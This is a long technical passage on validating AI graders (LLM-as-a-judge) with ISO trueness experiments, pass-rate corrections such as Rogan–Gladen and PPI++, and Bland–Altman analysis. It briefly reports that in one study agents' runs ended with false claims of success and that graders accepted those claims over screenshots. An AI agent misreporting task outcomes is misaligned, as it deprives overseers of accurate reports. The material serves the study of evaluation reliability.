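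Neither a single annotator's label nor a majority vote of the graders under test fits any of the four sources. In another part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 60 configurations judge whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct, with the verified answer in the prompt. The majority verdict became the reference label for the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the configurations agreed, and people resolved the other 47. On the 429 answers with a unanimous verdict, every configuration is right by definition. The graders' majority verdict estimates the general mean, so comparing one configuration with it can reveal B but not δ. The average accuracy of 96.5% does not count any error that nearly all the configurations made, although such errors may be rare when the prompt includes the right answer.

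In the 2020 edition of Part 4, ISO added requirements on the uncertainty of the reference value. AI developers rarely report this uncertainty, and it can change the conclusion of an experiment.

### A trueness experiment step by step

The experimenter takes an answer with an accepted reference value and has p configurations grade it n times each. The estimated method bias is the average of all the scores minus the reference value. To judge whether that estimate could be due to chance, the experimenter calculates its standard error from the variances in the earlier model.

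The average of n scores from one configuration varies for two reasons. The configuration has its own B, with variance s_L², and its random errors partly cancel, which leaves a variance of s_r²/n. Averaging over p independent configurations divides both by p. The reference value has an uncertainty of its own, u_ref, expressed as a standard deviation. If its error is independent of the graders' errors, its variance adds to theirs:

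standard error of the bias = √(s_L²/p + s_r²/(pn) + u_ref²)

In the example, s_L² is 15.8, s_r² is 0.67, p is 3 and n is 4. If the reference value of 70 is exact, the standard error is √(5.28 + 0.06), or 2.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 5 ± 4.5. The interval excludes zero, so the experimenter would report that the graders score this answer too high.

If 70 is the mean of three people's scores, and such scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the uncertainty of the mean is 6/√3, or 3.5 points. The standard error rises to √(5.28 + 0.06 + 12), or 4.2. The interval becomes 5 ± 8.2, which includes zero, so the same scores no longer establish a bias.

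The factor of 1.96 is only illustrative, because it assumes that the experimenter knows s_L, and three configurations give a poor estimate of it. Student's t distribution corrects for this with a factor of 4.3, which widens even the first interval to 5 ± 9.9. That interval includes zero, so with three configurations a bias of 5 points would remain unproven even against a perfect reference.

The formula also shows where more effort would help. Unlimited repeat gradings would remove only the 0.06 term. Thirty configurations with the same variance between them would cut the first term from 5.28 to 0.53, but the 12 from the three people would remain, and the interval would still be about ± 7. It would take 36 people to reduce the uncertainty of the reference to one point.

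If a team uses only configuration 2, B is part of the bias it wants to measure, so s_L² drops out of the formula. The configuration's bias is 9 ± 0.8 if the reference is exact and 9 ± 6.8 if the reference is the mean of three people, in which case nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

### Bias in 240 configurations

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating study is a much larger trueness experiment. They combined ten models, three prompts and four rating scales into 120 configurations, ran each on sentiment and toxicity, and converted every score to a scale from 1 to 7. The mean absolute bias was 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Individual configurations reached 0.76, and changing only the rating scale moved a configuration's bias by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, graders overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they treated zero as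 "neutral" rather than as the midpoint.

Their comparison with older software shows that bias alone is a poor measure of accuracy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Two rule-based sentiment programs, VADER and TextBlob, had biases of only 0.05 and 0.02 points, smaller than the average AI grader's, despite larger errors on individual sentences.

Random errors in the labels also matter much less when several hundred sentences are used. If people's ratings of a sentence had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of 15 ratings would have a standard error of 0.39 points. The average of those means over the 521 toxicity sentences would have a standard error of only 0.02 points, provided the errors are independent between sentences. Using more sentences would not reduce the error from a panel stricter than the population it represents, because such a panel would shift every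 reference value in the same direction.

These bias figures are averages over the whole scale. A grader that overrates mild sentences and underrates severe ones could have an average bias of zero. ISO allows for this by defining accuracy separately at each level of the property, because a chemical method may be accurate at low concentrations but not at high ones.

### Bias in pass/fail verdicts

ISO 5725 covers only continuous scales, but the idea of bias at each level also applies to pass/fail verdicts, which have only two levels. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the reference value for answers that truly fail is 0. The grader's average verdict on them is the share it passes, so its bias at that level is its false-accept rate. For answers that truly pass, the reference value is 1 and the grader's average verdict is 1 minus the share it fails, so its bias is minus the false-reject rate.

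Precision changes more than trueness does. *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions* (Takeshita and Suzuki, 2020) adapts ISO's variances to yes/no results. In one example, ten laboratories each test five times for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Eight detect it every time and two detect it three times out of five, for an overall detection rate of 92%. The repeatability variance is 0.060 and the between-laboratory variance is 0.016.

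In their model, the reproducibility variance equals the probability of a positive result times the probability of a negative one. A false-accept rate of 10% therefore gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With yes/no verdicts at a single level, the bias determines the total scatter, whereas a grader on a continuous scale can have a large bias and little scatter. The only further information repeat gradings can give about the yes/no verdicts is how much of the scatter comes from differences between configurations.

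### From error rates to a pass rate

Most users of a pass/fail grader want to know what share of a system's answers pass. Call the true share θ. Let q₁ be the share of truly passing answers that the grader passes (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of truly failing answers that it fails (its specificity). The false-reject rate is 1 − q₁ and the false-accept rate is 1 − q₀. Out of all the answers, the grader correctly passes θq₁ and wrongly passes (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Using p from here on for the grader's pass rate:

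p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The effect of a grader's error rates depends on how good the system being graded is. The table compares two graders. One has 10.4% false accepts and 0.1% false rejects, the rates Zhu measured for single checklist claims, applied here to whole answers. The other has 30% false accepts and 10% false rejects, a running example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

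| Answers that truly pass | Pass rate with Zhu's error rates | Pass rate with Lee and colleagues' error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.3% | 42% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 84% |

With Zhu's rates, the grader overstates the pass rate by 8.3 points when 20% of answers truly pass and by about one point when 90% do. The overstatement shrinks because stronger systems produce fewer wrong answers that the grader could accept. The 8.3-point figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for Zhu's false-accept rate, 5.5% to 15.5%, corresponds to an overstatement of roughly 4 to 12 points.

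The grader with 30% and 10% error rates overstates the pass rate of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. When the true pass rate is 75%, the two kinds of error cancel, so a validation on such a system would find no bias in the pass rate even though 15% of the verdicts were wrong. The errors also shrink differences between systems. If two systems have true pass rates of 20% and 90%, the 70-point gap between them appears as 42 points.

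Rearranging the formula explains the compression:

p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ

The factor in front of θ is Youden's J, which statisticians use to summarise medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. Here it is 0.6, so each point of true improvement adds 0.6 points to the reported pass rate.

### Graders that accept too readily

Several studies have found that graders are much better at recognising good answers than at catching bad ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini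 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%.

Percent agreement would have hidden this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With that mix, a grader that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones agrees with the experts 90.7% of the time, less often than a grader that accepts everything (92.5%). The first grader's pass rate is also close to the true rate, at 94.4% against 92.5%. But if it marked a system whose feedback was valid only half the time, it would pass 85.5% of the items.

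Combining graders did not solve the problem. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of invalid items. Jain and colleagues then let any four of the 14 veto an item, which reduced the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback to 2.8 points, from 17.6 for the worst single grader. But the veto still caught only 30.9% of invalid items. The estimates were close because the veto also rejected 4.5% of valid items, and with so few invalid items the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. If only half of a model's feedback were valid, the same rates would overstate the valid share by 32 points.

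The graders in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but later work often finds the same tendency. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests graders that judge whether an AI agent completed a computer task, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and two to one for the strongest graders. The graders relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they missed failed runs that ended with a claim of success. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best small models' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, by as much as twenty to one for Fanar. The fourth, ChatGPT, made the opposite error more often.

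Counts like these depend on both the grader's tendencies and the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. If 80% of the answers are wrong, a grader that misjudges right and wrong answers at the same rate will still make 80% of its errors by accepting wrong answers. *OSReward* gives firmer evidence because it also reports separately how often each grader recognised successes and failures. Most graders were lenient by that measure, while a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was strict.

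Other graders are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The grader failed another 10.8% that the raters passed, and passed the remaining 0.9%, which the raters failed. It marked 62.1% of answers correct, compared with 72.0% for the raters. It rejected 15% of the answers the raters passed (the false-reject rate) and accepted 3.2% of those they failed (the false-accept rate). It tended to fail answers that were right but not specific enough.

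The direction of error can also change with the model or the prompt while accuracy stays about the same. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test on exam questions, switching models changed the share of errors that were false accepts by up to 56.1 percentage points, and detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points. All the configurations marked the same 600 answers, so the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the difference.

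### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who knows both error rates can solve the pass-rate formula for θ. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) ÷ (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)

The hats mark estimates from data. Suppose a grader passes 630 of 1,000 answers from one system. People label another 200 of the system's answers, chosen at random, and pass 100 of them. The grader passes 90 of those 100 and 30 of the 100 that people failed, so q̂₁ is 0.9 and q̂₀ is 0.7. The corrected pass rate is (0.63 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 55%. This grader would pass 30% of answers if none were good and 90% if all were, and the observed 63% is 55% of the way between those two rates.

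Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data without estimating the two error rates. Of the 200 labelled answers, the grader passed 60% and people passed 50%. PPI subtracts this 10-point difference from the 63%, which gives 53%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the people's 50% and uses the grader only to adjust it:

θ̂ = people's pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled answers − grader's pass rate on labelled answers)

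With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. *PPI++* (2023) shows that the method is unbiased for any λ, so the analyst can choose the value that gives the smallest variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for that value. In this example, 75% of the labelled answers that the grader passed were truly good, compared with 12.5% of those it failed. The best λ is the difference between those shares, multiplied by the fraction of all answers that are unlabelled. This is 0.625 × 1,000/1,200, or 0.52. The estimate is 50% + 0.52 × 3%, or 51.6%.

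| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | 63.0% | ± 3.0 points |
| Human labels only | 50.0% | ± 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 55.0% | ± 10.0 points |
| PPI | 53.0% | ± 6.7 points |
| PPI++ | 51.6% | ± 5.7 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest interval, which excludes every other estimate in the table. This interval accounts for random variation in the system's answers but not for the grader's errors. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the labels alone, so here the developer would have done better to use the labels alone. PPI++ improves on the labels alone by about as much as adding 90 labels would. Even unlimited verdicts from this grader would help only about as much as adding 120 labels.

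Rogan–Gladen has a wide interval because it divides by J, which magnifies every error in the estimated rates. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, J was only 0.09 when Mistral Large graded another model's answers to biology questions, and the Rogan–Gladen interval covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. PPI++ is safer with a poor grader because the best λ approaches zero as J does, so the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels. Fiedler recommends reporting q̂₀, q̂₁ and J with confidence intervals so that readers can see whether a correction is likely to be stable.

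Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the grader is imperfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest possible variance for pass/fail data. They also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 41 to 49 labels per pair. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen. For some combinations of grader and chatbots, the uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

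Lee and colleagues nonetheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it does not require the labelled answers to have the same pass rate as the answers under test. Suppose 80% of the test answers truly pass, while the labelled set is still half passes and half fails. A grader with the error rates above would pass 78% of the test answers. PPI would subtract its 10 points and give 68%, whereas Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 80%. This advantage requires the grader to have the same error rates on both sets.

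### How many labels a correction needs

With a large number of grader verdicts, the width of a Rogan–Gladen interval depends almost entirely on the human labels. Lee and colleagues derive its variance from the uncertainty in p̂, q̂₀ and q̂₁:

variance = [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀ + θ̂² q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁] ÷ (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of unlabelled answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that truly fail and truly pass. In simulations, the corrected 95% intervals, with a small-sample adjustment, contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time. Intervals from uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except near the pass rate at which the two kinds of error cancel.

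As a guide to sample size, they report that a grader with 30% false accepts and 10% false rejects needs about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. That figure is for a grader that passes 30% of the answers. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected pass rate is zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If half the answers truly pass, the same variance formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 640.

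Splitting the labels unevenly between good and bad answers can shorten the interval. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind and use the resulting error rates to divide the rest. When a grader passes most answers, more labels are needed on truly passing ones, because the grader's false-reject rate then affects most of the data. A developer can't select truly failing answers before someone has labelled them, so this works best with an existing labelled collection.

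Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected grader gives a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited grader verdicts and a true pass rate of 50%, where the grader helps most. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Each vote came from a single user, so some of the graders' apparent errors may be noise in the votes. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The condition applies only to Rogan–Gladen, since PPI++ with a well-chosen λ does at least as well as the labels alone in large samples.

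Another option when there are few labels is to restrict the error rates to plausible values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, keeping each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the labelled answers. This restriction can introduce a small bias but reduces the variance. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that estimates the rates separately for answers the grader was more and less confident about lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

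All these methods treat the human label as the truth, so errors in the labels carry over into the corrected figure. They also need more labels when there are more than two verdicts, because the grader has a separate set of error rates for each one. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that sorted 1,000 papers into six categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and was biased toward the middle ones. They corrected its counts with 200 labels. The estimate for "weak accept" improved from 312 papers to 265, against a true count of 250. The estimate for "strong accept" went from 43 to 57, no closer to the true count of 50. Only about ten of the 200 labels would have fallen in that category.

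## Bland–Altman analysis step by step

Bland–Altman analysis uses the differences between two scores for each answer, one from the grader and one from the reference. It estimates how much a single answer's score is likely to change if the grader replaces the people who supplied the labels. Unlike a trueness experiment, it does not require an accepted reference value, which most validation sets lack.

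### Why correlation does not show agreement

Medical researchers used to answer that question with the correlation coefficient, r. Bland and Altman showed that two methods can correlate strongly and still disagree. They compared a large and a mini meter for peak flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out, in litres per minute. Seventeen of Bland's colleagues and relatives blew into both meters. The correlation between the two sets of readings was 0.94, but one person scored 178 on the large meter and 259 on the mini, and another scored 423 and 350.

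The differences, large meter minus mini, had a mean of −2.1 l/min and a standard deviation of 38.8 l/min. The mean plus and minus two standard deviations gives limits of agreement of −79.7 to 75.5 l/min, and the more exact multiplier of 1.96 gives −78.1 to 73.9. A doctor who switched meters could therefore see a reading change by almost 80 l/min in a patient whose lungs had not changed, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable.

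The correlation is high because r measures how close the points lie to a straight line, whichever line that is. Two methods agree only if the points lie on the line where both scores are equal. A grader that gave every answer half its reference score would have a correlation of 1, and so would one that added 20 points to every reference score.

Correlation also depends on how much the sample varies. The correlation r was 0.88 among people with a peak flow below 500 l/min and 0.90 among the rest. Both are lower than the 0.94 for the whole sample, even though the meters' agreement cannot be worse in both groups than overall. A developer can similarly raise r by adding a few terrible and a few excellent answers to the validation set.

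### An acceptable difference, set in advance

The first step, before anyone collects scores, is to decide how large a difference would be harmless. Bland and Altman suggest that a difference of 10 l/min would not affect a patient's treatment, while 100 l/min probably would. Statistics can't determine this limit, because it depends on how the measurement will be used. Gerke (2020), in *Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, compared seven sets of reporting advice and found broad consensus that researchers should set the limit in advance. Otherwise they can look at the results first and call whatever they found acceptable.

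Simundic's *Statistical analysis in method comparison studies* lists three bases that a clinical laboratory can use to set an acceptable difference: the effect on patients' outcomes, natural biological variation, and the state of the art. For a grader, the first becomes the effect on decisions. Suppose answers pass at 60 out of 100, all scores are whole numbers, and a person re-marks every answer that the grader scores from 50 to 69. If the grader and the reference never differ by more than 10 points, every answer on which they disagree about passing goes to a person. A difference of up to 10 points is therefore acceptable for this use.

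The state of the art would be how much two human graders differ. That is easier to measure but sets a low bar where people disagree widely. Gerke's longer review, *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, notes that limits may be harder to set in advance when a study compares raters instead of instruments. AI grading has the same difficulty.

### A worked example

The next step is to pair each answer's two scores and calculate their difference (grader minus reference) and their average. The ten answers below are invented.

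| Reference | Grader | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | +12 | 46 |
| 50 | 58 | +8 | 54 |
| 55 | 66 | +11 | 60.5 |
| 60 | 64 | +4 | 62 |
| 65 | 73 | +8 | 69 |
| 70 | 72 | +2 | 71 |
| 75 | 80 | +5 | 77.5 |
| 80 | 79 | −1 | 79.5 |
| 85 | 86 | +1 | 85.5 |
| 90 | 88 | −2 | 89 |

The correlation is 0.98. The mean difference is +4.8 points, and the standard deviation of the differences, s, is 4.87 points. The limits of agreement are therefore 4.8 ± 1.96 × 4.87, or −4.7 to 14.3 points. The upper limit exceeds the acceptable difference of 10 points.

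With only ten answers, these figures are uncertain. The standard error of the mean difference is s/√n, and that of each limit is about √(3s²/n). Multiplying by 2.26, the value from Student's t distribution for ten pairs, gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 4.8 | 1.3 to 8.3 |
| Lower limit | −4.7 | −10.8 to 1.3 |
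| Upper limit | 14.3 | 8.3 to 20.4 |

The interval for the upper limit includes 10, so ten answers are too few to tell whether the grader meets the requirement. Estimating each limit to within two points would take about 70 answers with the same scatter.

The limits of agreement matter more than whether the mean difference is statistically significant. The peak flow meters had no significant bias, but their limits were too wide. In another of Bland and Altman's examples, a sensor that measures blood oxygen through the skin read lower than an established monitor by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70. That bias was significant, but Bland and Altman judged the sensor good enough to replace the monitor because the limits of agreement were −2.0 to 2.8 percentage points.

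### What the plot shows

The Bland–Altman plot shows the average of the two scores on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis, with horizontal lines at the mean difference and the two limits of agreement. In the example, the points fall from +12 on the left to −2 on the right. The grader scores the three weakest answers 8 to 12 points above the reference, but adds almost nothing to the three strongest. This steady change in the difference along the scale is called proportional bias.

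The grader exceeds the reference by an average of 8.6 points on the five weakest answers and 1.0 on the five strongest, but the summary figures don't show this difference. All ten points lie inside the limits, and the correlation is 0.95 in both groups. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) describes Lin's concordance coefficient as the correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in mean and spread. This coefficient falls to 0.89, which indicates some disagreement but not where on the scale it lies.

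Subtracting the mean difference of 4.8 from every score would also be a poor correction. It would leave the weakest answer 7.2 points above its reference score and the strongest 6.8 points below. If the five weakest answers came from one AI system and the five strongest from another, the systems would be 26 points apart on the reference scores but only 18.4 points apart on the grader's scores. If the validation set had contained only strong answers, the mean difference would have been close to zero.

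### Limits that follow the trend

When the bias changes along the scale, a regression can replace the single mean difference. *How do I estimate limits of agreement when the mean or SD ...* (Bland, 2009) explains the method, which Bland and Altman published in 1999.

The analyst first fits a straight line to the plot. For the ten answers, the line is:

expected difference = 25.8 − 0.303 × average

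The 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.45 to −0.16, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. The analyst then fits a second line to the points' absolute distances from the first, to see whether the scatter also changes along the scale. In the example, this line is almost flat, with an average distance of 2.09 points. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the average absolute distance from the mean. The standard deviation is therefore 2.6 points, and the limits are the expected difference ± 5.1.

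| Average of the two scores | Expected difference | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +10.7 | 5.5 to 15.8 |
| 65 | +6.1 | 1.0 to 11.3 |
| 80 | +1.6 | −3.5 to 6.7 |

The new limits are narrower everywhere because the trend no longer counts as scatter. They are also more informative about the pass mark. Around 65, the upper limit is slightly more than 10 points, so an answer with a reference score of 59 could get 70 from the grader and pass without a person checking it. The grader meets the requirement for strong answers.

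Bland's example compares 88 pairs of finger-prick and laboratory blood glucose measurements. The ordinary limits, −2.06 to 2.78 mmol/L, contained 84 of the 88 differences, the expected 95%. But the limits were too wide at the low end of the scale and too narrow at the high end, where all four exceptions occurred. Limits can therefore contain the right percentage of differences overall and still be wrong for part of the score range.

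### Assumptions that grading can break

The ordinary limits assume that the differences have the same mean and standard deviation along the whole scale and are roughly normally distributed. You can check these assumptions with the plot and a histogram. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, complain that many researchers treat the plot as the whole analysis and few draw the histogram.

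A scale with a maximum restricts the differences near the top. If the two scores average 95 out of 100, they can't differ by more than 10 points, and if they average 98, by more than 4. Easy answers that get full marks from both the grader and the reference shrink the standard deviation for the whole set. Suppose half the answers get full marks from both, and the differences for the other half have a standard deviation of 8. The calculated limits are ± 11.1, but about one in six of the differences in the second half fall outside them. Bland and Altman recommend taking logarithms when the scatter grows in proportion to the measurement, but this does not help when the scatter shrinks near the maximum.

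Limits of agreement are less informative on coarse scales. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the differences are also whole numbers. If 70% of answers have identical scores and 15% differ by one point in each direction, the limits are about ±1.07, a difference that can't occur. The three percentages are more informative than these limits. With pass/fail verdicts, the mean difference is the gap between the two pass rates, and the false-accept and false-reject rates describe the disagreement better.

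If the grader scores from 1 to 5 and people score from 0 to 100, the difference between their scores is meaningless. For such cases, Bland and Altman suggest using regression to predict the old method's result from the new one's, which here means predicting the human score from the grader's. The 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the human score for a single new case, then replaces the limits of agreement.

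**Rare failures.** A grader may mark hundreds of answers accurately and then give a good one zero because it misread the format. In a set of 100 differences with a standard deviation of 5, changing one to −80 widens the limits from about ± 10 to about ± 18.5. The new limits are too wide for the ordinary answers and still don't include the failure, so a report should count such failures separately rather than leave them out.

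### Several answers to one question

The limits also assume that the pairs of scores are independent. A validation set may contain 50 answers to each of 20 questions, and an ambiguous rubric can make the grader generous on every answer to one of those questions. Patients measured several times present the same problem, which Bland and Altman (2007), in *Agreement Between Methods of Measurement with Multiple Observations Per Individual*, address by splitting the variance of the differences into two parts:

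variance of a single difference = variance between questions + variance within questions

Questions take the place of the patients in Bland and Altman's version. If every question has m answers, a one-way analysis of variance estimates the between-question variance as (mean square between questions − mean square within questions) ÷ m. The within-question variance is estimated by the mean square within questions.

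Bland and Altman applied this method to 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients. The variance of the differences was 0.81 between patients and 0.17 within them, which gives a total standard deviation of 0.99. Treating the pairs as if they came from 60 different patients gave a standard deviation of 0.96, and the limits of agreement were the same to one decimal place, −1.3 to 2.5.

Ignoring the grouping does much more harm to the confidence intervals. Suppose the grader's average difference varies between the 20 questions with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the differences within a question have a standard deviation of 3. A single difference then has a standard deviation of 5. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent gives the mean difference a standard error of 5/√1,000, or 0.16 points. The correct figure is √(16/20 + 9/1,000), or 0.90, nearly six times as large. More answers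 to the same questions would hardly reduce it. Bland and Altman cite a medical study whose data are also grouped, with 2,390 observations from seven patients.

### Repeated gradings

Repeated gradings of the same answer need a different calculation, because the true score stays the same. If a developer averages four gradings of each answer and compares the averages with the labels, the limits will be too narrow for anyone who grades each answer once. Bland and Altman restore the missing scatter:

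variance of a single difference = variance of the differences between averages + (1 − 1/m₁)s₁² + (1 − 1/m₂)s₂²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of gradings per answer by the grader and by people, and s₁ and s₂ are their repeatability standard deviations. Suppose the differences between the grader's four-run averages and single human labels have a standard deviation of 5, and the grader's repeatability standard deviation is 3. The variance of the differences for a single grading is then 25 + 0.75 × 9 = 31.75, so the limits of agreement are ± 11.0 around the mean difference, compared with ± 9.8 for the four-run averages. The narrower limits are correct only for users who will also average four gradings.

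### The dispute over the horizontal axis

Plotting the difference between the grader's score and the reference score against the reference score creates a slope even when the grader has no bias, as Bland and Altman (1995) show in *Comparing methods of measurement*. Reporting the grader's average error separately for answers that people scored 1, 2, 3 and so on has the same problem. If a person marks an answer five points too low, its point on the plot moves five points to the left and five points up, because the label's error affects both axes. The answers with the lowest labels include many that people marked too harshly by chance, so the grader appears generous on them. It appears strict on the answers with the highest labels because people marked many of those too generously by chance.

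If the two methods have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the difference and the reference is −√((1 − ρ)/2), and the regression slope is ρ − 1. With ρ = 0.6, even an unbiased grader would appear to give 8 points too many to answers labelled 20 points below average. Reports that a grader is generous to weak answers need checking for this artefact.

Plotting the differences against the grader's score tilts the points the other way. In 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, taken from the finger (the new method) and the arm (the standard), the difference had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading, and +0.17 with the average of the two.

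Using the average removes the artefact only if the two methods have equal random error. The trend in that plot depends on which set of scores has the larger variance:

covariance of difference and average = (grader's variance − reference's variance) ÷ 2

The variances can differ because of proportional bias or because one method is noisier. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 15, and random errors have a standard deviation of 2 for an unbiased grader and 6 for the reference labels. The slope of the differences (grader minus reference) is −0.14 against the reference and −0.07 against the average, so plotting against the average halves the artefact here but does not eliminate it.

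Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2 ...*, argues for plotting the differences against the reference value instead of the mean of the two methods. The makers of Analyse-it, a statistics program, follow this rule because they consider a reference method the best estimate of the true value. If the reference has no error, it can't create an artificial slope, and averaging it with a noisy method would make the horizontal axis less accurate.

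Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem with simulated data in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two ...*. Their reference was almost exact, and the new method gave 7 + 0.75 × the true value, plus random error. Its bias therefore ran from +0.75 at the bottom of the range to −5.5 at the top. The differences showed no trend when plotted against the average, because compressing the scale reduced the variance of the new method's results by almost exactly as much as random error increased it. Regressing the new method's results on the reference gave a slope of 0.79, close to the true 0.75. A noisy grader that compresses the scale could likewise show no trend on the ordinary plot despite its bias.

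Taffé and colleagues recommend plotting the reference on the horizontal axis when the variance of the true values is at least 100 times the variance of the reference's errors. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation of the labels' errors must be 1.5 points or less. If each rater's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 6 points, reaching 1.5 takes the average of 16 raters' scores per answer. A single rater's opinion would not meet the condition, but labels could meet it if the answers were written to contain known errors.

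In *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, Hopkins (2004) proposes replacing the Bland–Altman plot with a regression that predicts the reference from the new method. Hopkins simulated a manufacturer who calibrates an instrument with such a regression and a researcher who then checks it on 400 new people. The regression correctly showed no bias, with a slope of 1.03, but the Bland–Altman plot had a slope of 0.19, which Hopkins considers an artefact.

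The disagreement comes partly from two meanings of "unbiased". Hopkins calls a grader unbiased if the answers it scores 80 have an average reference score of 80. ISO calls it unbiased if answers with a true score of 80 get an average score of 80 from it. A grader with random error can't meet both conditions, even against a perfect reference. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for true scores and 5 for the grader's errors. The regression multiplies each score's distance from the mean by 0.8, so an answer that is truly 20 points above average gets a score only 16 points above average, on average. Part of the slope in Hopkins's plot is therefore a real bias in ISO's sense. Hopkins's definition suits predicting an answer's reference score from the grader's score, while ISO's suits comparing the average scores of a weak and a strong system.

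Mansournia, Waters and Nazemipour reply that Hopkins applied the Bland–Altman method to validating a prediction model, which it was not intended for, and wrongly used least-squares regression with a predictor that contains error. They think Krouwer generalises from a narrow and somewhat unrealistic case. Their point about regression holds if the aim is to find how the grader's scores relate to true scores. But least squares still predicts the reference without bias when the predictor contains error, as Batterham (2004) acknowledges in *Commentary on Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*. Batterham also found that the artefact in the Bland–Altman plot nearly disappears when the errors are small compared with the range of true values.

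| Position | Recommended analysis | Assumption about error in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Bland and Altman | Difference against average | Similar in size to the new method's error |
| Krouwer; Taffé and colleagues | Difference against reference | Negligible |
| Hopkins | Regression of the reference on the new method | Random error is allowed, because users want to predict the reference |
| Mansournia and colleagues | Bland–Altman analysis for comparing methods | Usually present |

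Plotting the differences against the average is safer when the labels come from one or two people, while plotting them against the reference is safer for constructed answers or questions with a provable answer. The choice hardly matters in the worked example, because the slope is −0.27 against the reference, −0.30 against the average and −0.33 against the grader's score. The correlation is 0.98, so random error is too small to produce any of these slopes.

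The plot can't show whether the grader is too generous to weak answers or the human markers were too harsh on them. Telling the two apart requires information about errors in the labels, which errors-in-variables regression uses.

### How the results relate to trueness and precision

The mean difference estimates a relative bias:

mean difference = grader's bias − reference's bias

This equals the grader's bias in ISO's sense only if the reference has none.

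The limits have a looser connection to precision. If the errors are independent and the bias is constant along the scale, the variance of the differences has three parts:

variance of differences = grader's random error + reference's random error + answer-specific disagreement

The last part covers answers that the grader and the reference consistently score differently. Errors they share on an answer still cancel out.

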